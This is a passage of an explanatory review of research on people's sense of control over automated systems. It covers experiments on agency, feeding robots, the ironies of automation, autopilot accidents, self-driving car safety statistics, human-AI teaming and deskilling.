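Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, found that people could feel more in control when a computer ignored some of their commands. Seventeen students pressed left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half the trials, the computer ignored any command that would have turned the dot away from the square when it was already heading roughly the right way. In those trials, it ignored 32% of commands at the shortest delay and 50% at the longest.

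At the two longer delays, students finished faster with this assistance and also rated their control higher. At the shortest delay, it made no significant difference to their speed or their ratings. Nobody had told the students about the assistance, and only one noticed how often the dot failed to respond. Wen and colleagues conclude that people judge their control partly by how well they are doing.

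Even luck can affect how much control people feel they have. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people steered a dot to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue. They succeeded if the target was white when they reached it and failed if it was blue. The steering was almost identical in both cases, but people reported more control after a success.

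However, performance does not fully explain how much control people feel. The students in Wen and colleagues' study did about as well with assistance and a 400-millisecond delay as they did unaided with a 100-millisecond delay, but they felt less in control in the assisted condition.

### How the results fit together

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help in smaller steps. In each of two experiments, 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving target. The computer blended the person's input with the correct position, much as in shared control, and the level of automation was the computer's share. If the joystick alone would have put the cursor 100 pixels off, the person saw it 67 pixels off at 33% automation and 10 pixels off at 90%. The researchers did not tell the participants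 about this.

People moving a cursor felt significantly more in control at 33% automation than with none. Between 66% and 90%, their ratings of control did not differ significantly from those with no automation, and at 95% and 100% they felt less in control. They rated their own performance far higher with full automation than with none. Success seems to have strengthened their feeling of control until the cursor no longer plausibly followed their hand movements.

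Cue integration theory can account for this. According to the theory, people judge whether they caused something by combining several clues, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. One clue is whether the result matches what they expected from their own movement, and another is whether they reached their goal.

The same assistance could raise or lower felt control, depending on how much weight the match gets. In an invented example, felt control is the weighted average of two clues, match and success, each scored from 0 to 1. Assistance that overrides mistakes lowers the match from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises success from 0.5 to 0.9. If a delay makes the match hard to judge, so that it gets only a third of the weight, felt control rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If feedback is clear and the match gets 90% of the weight, felt control falls from 0.77 to 0.63.

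In Wen and colleagues' study, students acted continuously, could not easily connect each key press with its delayed effect, and did better with help. In the flight simulator, the computer took over whole steps of the person's job, and this was obvious. Success may affect binding too. Limerick and colleagues describe a joystick experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which binding weakened as the computer took over more of the movement, but only when people missed the target.

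The theory is one possible explanation, but some of the contrast may come from the measures, since Coyle and colleagues measured only binding, while Wen and Ueda and their colleagues used only ratings. Wen and colleagues attribute the missing effect at the shortest delay to clearer feedback, but the assistance did not make students significantly faster at that delay, so the students had little extra success to take credit for.

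### Control without commands

Gupta and colleagues use "implicit control" to mean that a robot acts autonomously but adjusts to the user's natural behaviour. They reanalysed comments from studies of two feeding robots. The first, WAFFLE, uses sensors in glasses to detect head movements, chewing and speech. It pauses while the person is busy and brings the next bite when they seem ready. The second, CRAFTT, uses a camera to monitor facial expressions, head movements and gaze for signs of discomfort, and adjusts how fast the fork approaches and how far from the mouth it stops.

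Seventeen people compared WAFFLE with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and another that delivered food at fixed intervals. Another 26 compared CRAFTT with a robot that did not adapt. Many said they felt in control although they had given no commands. In 11 of 15 relevant responses about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT, people linked this feeling to the robot's responsiveness. The fixed-interval robot saved people about as much work as WAFFLE did, but they felt less in control with it.

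Some people, however, preferred opening their mouths because it was a clear signal, and some liked the consistency of the robot that did not adapt. WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect that a person was still chewing, so people had to watch it, and some felt they had to sit "unnaturally still".

The evidence is limited. In each study, one researcher sorted the comments, starting from themes the team expected to find, and some of the team had helped build the robots. The counts include only participants who mentioned a theme. Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments, both in the WAFFLE study, and people who can feed themselves may judge a feeding robot differently. In the CRAFTT study, the comments answered a question about which robot people would choose, not about control.

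Still, the results give Müller some support, because people can feel in control of a system without commanding it. But the feeling may have been inaccurate. One CRAFTT user said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions." Gupta and colleagues report that reactions changed only the robot's speed and stopping distance, so this user may have overestimated their influence. The team suggests combining implicit control with an explicit safety override.

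### A little control over the result

A small amount of real control can make people much more willing to rely on a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid people according to how well they forecast students' test scores. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. When they could adjust the model's forecasts, they were considerably more likely to choose it, made more accurate forecasts as a result, and were more satisfied with the process.

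People who could adjust a model's forecast by only a few points were about as willing to use the model as those who could adjust it further. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control rather than as much as possible. But a five-point adjustment can't fix a forecast that is 30 points off, so a limit people are comfortable with may still prevent them from correcting a serious error.

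People also want to keep control of systems they trust. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, presented in October 2026) studied this with 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students. Each participant answered seven questions about short videos and then saw an answer described as an AI system's. They rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4 and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject its help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully.

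Of the 392 trials, 217 had a trust rating of 3 or 4. In 172 of these (79.3%), participants chose to keep control, by checking the result in 146 cases and rejecting the help in 26. Full delegation still rose with trust, from 12% of trials rated 3 to 42% of those rated 4. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher.

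However, these were statements about a future task, and promising to check an answer takes no effort. Real delegation can look different, as with the experienced Claude Code users who often switched on full auto-approval. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose recording what people hand over and inspect during real work, and when they take back control.

### A benefit or a deception

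A feeling of control can be worth having for its own sake. Someone who relies on a robot to eat may enjoy a meal more if the robot seems to follow their pace, and WAFFLE let people carry on a conversation without managing each bite. It harms no one if such a person slightly overestimates their influence over the robot.

Feeling in control becomes dangerous when people use that feeling to judge whether they could prevent a mistake. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) lists timing, predictability and alignment among the factors that affect whether people feel in control. A designer can adjust the timing without giving the user more control. Bennett and colleagues describe experiments in which electrical stimulation moved people's muscles before they could react themselves. Delaying the stimulation slightly made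 people feel more agency, although it still came before their own response.

Wen and colleagues suggest that automation would probably strengthen operators' sense of agency if it improved their performance without their noticing. This would be deceptive and risky. In sample recordings from Ueda and colleagues' experiment, the person's joystick movements strayed further from the target as the help increased, while the cursor stayed close to it. A driver whose car corrected mistakes without their knowledge could come to overrate their own steering.

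Designers may not need to hide the help. Ueda and colleagues report that in a follow-up to Wen and colleagues' experiment, people felt more in control with assistance even when they knew about it. A feeling of control is much less likely to be a deception if it persists after people are told honestly what the machine does.

People can feel in control without having meaningful human control, and employers can profit from the difference. Bennett and colleagues warn that a feeling of autonomy can serve as an "alibi" for giving people less real choice. They cite companies that let workers manage some parts of their jobs under an arrangement that brought extra stress, unrecorded work and skipped toilet breaks. In *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*, Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023) raise a similar concern about systems that explain themselves. A full explanation would overwhelm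 the user while the system is acting, and one given afterwards may create only "pseudo-accountability".

People can also feel too little responsibility for something they control. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people who ordered others to act had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves. The orders went to people, but someone who gives an AI agent a job might likewise feel less responsible for the outcome, even though they chose the goal and the limits.

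### The meaning of delegated work

Delegation can change what a job means to the person who does it. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl imagine an author with an autonomous typewriter. An ordinary typewriter affects how the author writes, but the author never feels that the typewriter is writing the book. The autonomous one produces text for the author to edit, and "editing is not writing." The author now has a different job, not just an easier one, and may no longer feel responsible for the text. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also cite a study of drivers who found adaptive cruise control supportive but found driving with it less meaningful, although they were still steering.

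They draw on a list of five things that make work meaningful: a purpose, social relationships, the use and development of skills, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. A delegated task can keep its purpose but offer less use of skill and less recognition, because it is harder to say whose achievement the result is. Giving the worker a veto would protect some autonomy but not restore the skilled work. Bennett and colleagues found several papers suggesting that people lose some of their agency when they make decisions about an activity but don't carry it out. Doing things for themselves helped people in supported living maintain their sense of who they were.

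This argument is a position rather than an experimental result, and it depends on which tasks people value. Giving up control temporarily can increase it over a longer period, as when people block distracting websites to pursue their own goals. An author may gain time to write by handing over invoices, but may be left with the invoices after handing over the writing. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl therefore want designers to divide work according to people's psychological needs as well as performance, which means asking workers which parts of the job they want to keep.

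## What is lost when people step back

An author who leaves the writing to an autonomous typewriter also stops practising. If the machine breaks down near a deadline, the author has to write the hardest chapter by hand, with less skill than before and perhaps without having followed the earlier chapters closely. The strongest evidence against giving up direct control is about losses like these, which people don't notice while the machine works.

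### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation in factories and power plants leaves operators responsible for the hard cases. Engineers automate a process partly because they think its operators are unreliable, yet they leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate and expect them to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

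Operators who mostly monitor an automated process are badly prepared to take control of it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so after a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators usually have to take over when the plant is already behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

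People who step back from direct control also lack up-to-date knowledge of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for that and must act on very little information.

People who step back cannot realistically keep up by watching closely. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the computer processes more information than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

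Researchers call people "out of the loop" when they no longer follow an automated process closely enough to take it over well. Bainbridge noted that early automated plants might be relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. At one plant, operators switched the process back to manual on night shifts unless managers were present. Bainbridge suggested that skill matters to people partly because it assures them they could take over if necessary.

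The paper bases its argument on earlier studies of operators and does not compare more and less automated versions of the same plant. Its reasoning still appears in textbooks. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, warn that when a designer automates everything possible, the person's job becomes whatever tasks are left.

### The lumberjack effect

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should help while it works and do more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues) describes how Onnasch and others tested it in 2014 by combining 18 experiments.

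The team ranked the versions of a system within each experiment from least to most automated. A version ranked higher if it did more of a given function, or if it also took over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The team then calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of each outcome, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical):

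| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The workload result was too weak to be sure of, but the other three results fit the lumberjack effect.

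Performance after a breakdown fell most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with a correlation of −0.90. When a program clearly displays a patient's symptoms, the doctor still has to choose a treatment, which may keep the doctor familiar with the case. However, only two of the experiments that included this change measured performance after a breakdown, so the correlation is much less certain than its size suggests.

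The correlations also show which version did better but not by how much, so they are not enough to determine whether more automation is worth having. Suppose a more automated system saves 2 minutes on each job when it works and adds 198 minutes when it fails. It saves time overall only if it fails in fewer than 1 in 100 jobs. Average time saved would be the wrong measure for a system that can kill people.

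Most participants in earlier studies were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The crews carried out procedures with software that automated the steps to four degrees, and had to deal with a relief valve that stuck open. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during the failure did not appear.

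Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms:

- The valve failed, but the procedure software did not. More help from software that keeps working could easily make a fault elsewhere in the plant easier to manage.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
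- With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect.
- Nobody measured routine performance, so the study could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), which added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance. The extra data address the criticism about sample size, but not the one about the valve. The crews' automation always worked correctly, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns people whose automation stops working or gives them wrong instructions.

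The trade-off therefore has reasonable support from laboratory tasks, mostly with novices, but there is little evidence either way for professionals. Even Wickens and colleagues consider its relevance to complex work an open question. Designers should be wary of assuming either that a nuclear crew will respond like students in a laboratory or that training protects the crew.

### Automation of middling ability

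In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot kept correcting the plane's tendency to turn until it no longer could. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990), Norman blames accidents like this on poor feedback rather than too much automation. Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had instead handed the controls to the first officer. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have looked for the cause. The captain gives up direct control in both cases, but stays informed only when the first officer comments on what is happening.

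People can miss feedback even when the information is available to them. On another flight, the autopilot compensated for a fuel leak by turning the control wheel, in plain view of the crew. Nobody noticed until the second officer remarked on an odd fuel reading. When researchers informally re-created the incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the turned wheel again, despite having read the accident report.

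People can fall out of the loop without any automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated, and perhaps died, during the approach. The first officer called out that the plane was too low and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered. Norman also reports a United Airlines study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during a simulated landing, and a quarter of the simulated planes hit the ground.

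Norman argued that automation had reached an awkward middle level. It could take over ordinary work, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or explain its actions to people who might have to step in. Norman thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. On this view, partial autonomy could be worse than both manual control and a much more capable machine.

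This partly supports Müller, since Norman's remedy may be a more capable machine that interacts with people more like a colleague. But Norman wanted the machine to converse with the crew so that they could take back control, while Müller wanted people to stop seeking control. Norman's case also rests on a few accidents and thought experiments, and he acknowledged that accident rates had fallen as aircraft became more automated.

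Norman admitted that nobody knew how to build such a machine. A program can easily watch for one known problem, such as an autopilot that is correcting more than usual, but the next problem will be different. A machine that comments on everything becomes a nuisance. Language models have made it much easier for software to describe what it detects, but a designer still has to decide which observations deserve a pilot's attention.

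### Drivers asked to take over

Cars offer a test of Norman's idea, because companies have tried both partial and full automation. In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers promised to pay constant attention and knew that a camera was recording them. *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, describes one who turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop and charge a phone. Others napped or put on makeup, according to a Waymo briefing reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017).

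The volunteers liked the cars. All of them found their commute less stressful and tiring, and one had enough energy left to exercise and cook dinner. But they were also less able to recover from a failure, and this could not be inferred from their enthusiasm.

Google considered ways of keeping drivers attentive, then decided to build cars that never needed them to take over. Waymo cites one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely and another in which some took up to 17. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds and 1,600 feet in 17. Phones make the problem worse. In Stanford research reported by Arkansas Online (2017), most drivers who had been playing a smartphone game needed more than five seconds.

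Google's test used volunteers from one company and had no comparison group, and Google also wanted to serve people who cannot drive. Later findings are mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers of partly automated cars looked away from the road much more often, while others did not.

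A driverless car still needs a plan for situations it cannot handle. DSHR's Blog (2026) compares Waymo's approach to always keeping an airliner within reach of a diversion airport. The car stops somewhere safe and contacts remote staff, who advise it but do not drive it. Stopping can frustrate the drivers stuck behind it, but nobody has to understand a dangerous situation within seconds.

### Driverless and supervised cars

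By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. There were 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 48% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the regulator and that other researchers can check. Much of the method comes from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who matched the human figures to the same vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo also raised the human injury rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the comparison would still show roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes for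 Waymo's cars.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. Its apparent benefit depends heavily on the comparison. The Next Web (2026) gives Tesla's figures for the supervised system and the average US driver, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives those for Teslas that people drove themselves:

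| Cars and drivers | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas using the supervised system | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| Average US driver | 660,000 |

The supervised system looks eight times as safe as the average driver, but only about 2.4 times as safe as a person driving a Tesla with features such as automatic braking. Tesla calls comparisons within its own fleet the most valid. In a letter to the regulator, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objected that, for the comparison with the average driver, Tesla counted its own crashes when an airbag deployed but other drivers' crashes when a vehicle had to be towed away, a standard that includes many milder crashes.

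Comparisons within the fleet are fairer but can still be biased. Drivers can choose when to use the system, and may drive themselves in snow or heavy traffic. Koopman writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was active within five seconds of the impact. If a driver took over to correct the system's mistake and crashed eight seconds later, the crash would not count against the system, even though some drivers need that long to regain control safely.

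The closest available comparison between the two approaches uses airbag deployments. Airbags deployed in a Waymo about once every 20 million miles, while Teslas under supervision had a major collision, usually one that set off an airbag, once every 5.3 million. Waymo's record looks about four times better, even though its figures come from city streets, where crashes are more common than on motorways. But Waymo maintains its own fleet and chooses where it operates, while Tesla's customers drive all over the country. Supervision alone can't explain the gap, because the cars also have different sensors and software.

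Removing the driver does not by itself make a car safe. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles driven by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, many of which carried a company safety monitor. This was about four times the rate of minor collisions that Tesla gives for the average driver. The comparison may be too harsh, because robotaxi companies must report even light contact that causes damage, while ordinary drivers often report nothing. Fourteen crashes are also too few for a precise estimate.

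The car data support only part of Norman's view. Waymo's results show that a capable enough machine can do very well without a driver to take over. But Tesla's *Article 39* reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the supervised system than with manual driving and active safety features. Drivers' choices about when to use the system may explain some of that difference, but the figures do not show that partial autonomy is worse than less autonomy.

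### When a person makes the machine worse

Keeping a person involved is supposed to improve decisions as well as provide a backup. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

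Adding AI tended to help when people outperformed it, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the result worse. Combining the two reduced performance on decisions, such as whether a review was fake. Combinations did better on creative work, although few of the experiments covered it.

A person can make an AI system's results worse by overruling it in the wrong cases. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a person overrules it in 20. If this fixes five errors but spoils 15 correct answers, the pair gets only 80 right. The person can correct some of the system's errors, but would have to know which cases to overrule to improve the result. People in the experiment by Fügener and colleagues had the same difficulty, because they could not tell which photographs to pass to the classifier.

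The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023 and used AI systems that are now obsolete, but the problem persisted with stronger models. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. Some of the people using the models left out important details, and others did not pick the right condition from the model's suggestions.

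In that study, the person had information the model needed but had to decide what to pass on. An AI system that leads the work could prompt the person for it. This arrangement improved accuracy on the planning task in *Human Tool*. As AI becomes better than people at more tasks, a person who can overrule every answer will more often reduce accuracy, unless they have information the system lacks.

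This evidence favours Müller on routine performance. It also makes Bainbridge's problem harder to avoid, because someone who rightly stops overruling the machine gets less practice at judging it.

### Skills that fade or never form

A study of doctors provides some evidence that skills fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards.

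All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the change. The six-percentage-point drop is large enough to take seriously, and a trial that follows doctors with and without regular AI use could show how much of it AI caused.

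Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how AI assistance affects learning new skills. They asked 52 developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the group with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The assistant did not make developers significantly faster at the tasks.

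The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone would need to supervise a coding agent. Among people who used the assistant, those who asked it for explanations tended to score higher than those who had it write the code, although they chose their own approach and may have been more curious from the start. The quiz came soon after a short task, so the results do not show how months of working with AI would affect people's skills.

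Losing a skill does little harm unless someone will need it again. The doctors still need theirs whenever the AI is unavailable or misses something, and the programmers need theirs as long as someone expects them to check the code. A company that relies on people as a backup has to pay for their practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them time in a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

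Another option is adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. In *Teaming with Technology*, Jessica Johnson combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

### When the losses are smaller

A person who is out of the loop can still recover from a mistake that is easy to undo. Someone who discovers in the afternoon that an agent rearranged the wrong folder that morning can restore it without having watched. They need to know roughly what the folder should contain, but they do not need a pilot's quick reactions. However, mistakes can usually be undone only for a limited time. If the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, a user who notices a mistaken deletion on day 31 cannot reverse it.

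Failures therefore also need to be easy to notice. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and warned that a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. A system can report that it is compensating more than usual before it reaches its limit, which the 747's autopilot did not do. Wickens argued in a 2021 talk for NASA that more transparent automation can reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail. This matters especially for AI agents, because the failures users expect to miss may be the most serious ones.

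The third protection is a safe state that the system can reach without help. When shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends doing it automatically. A car can often pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. The stopping point also matters, because a car is not safe on a railway crossing, and an agent that stops halfway through paying a company's staff leaves some of them unpaid. The system has to identify which stopping points are safe and keep one within reach.

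Some failures happen too fast for a person to do anything useful, however well trained. For these, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not do that and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.
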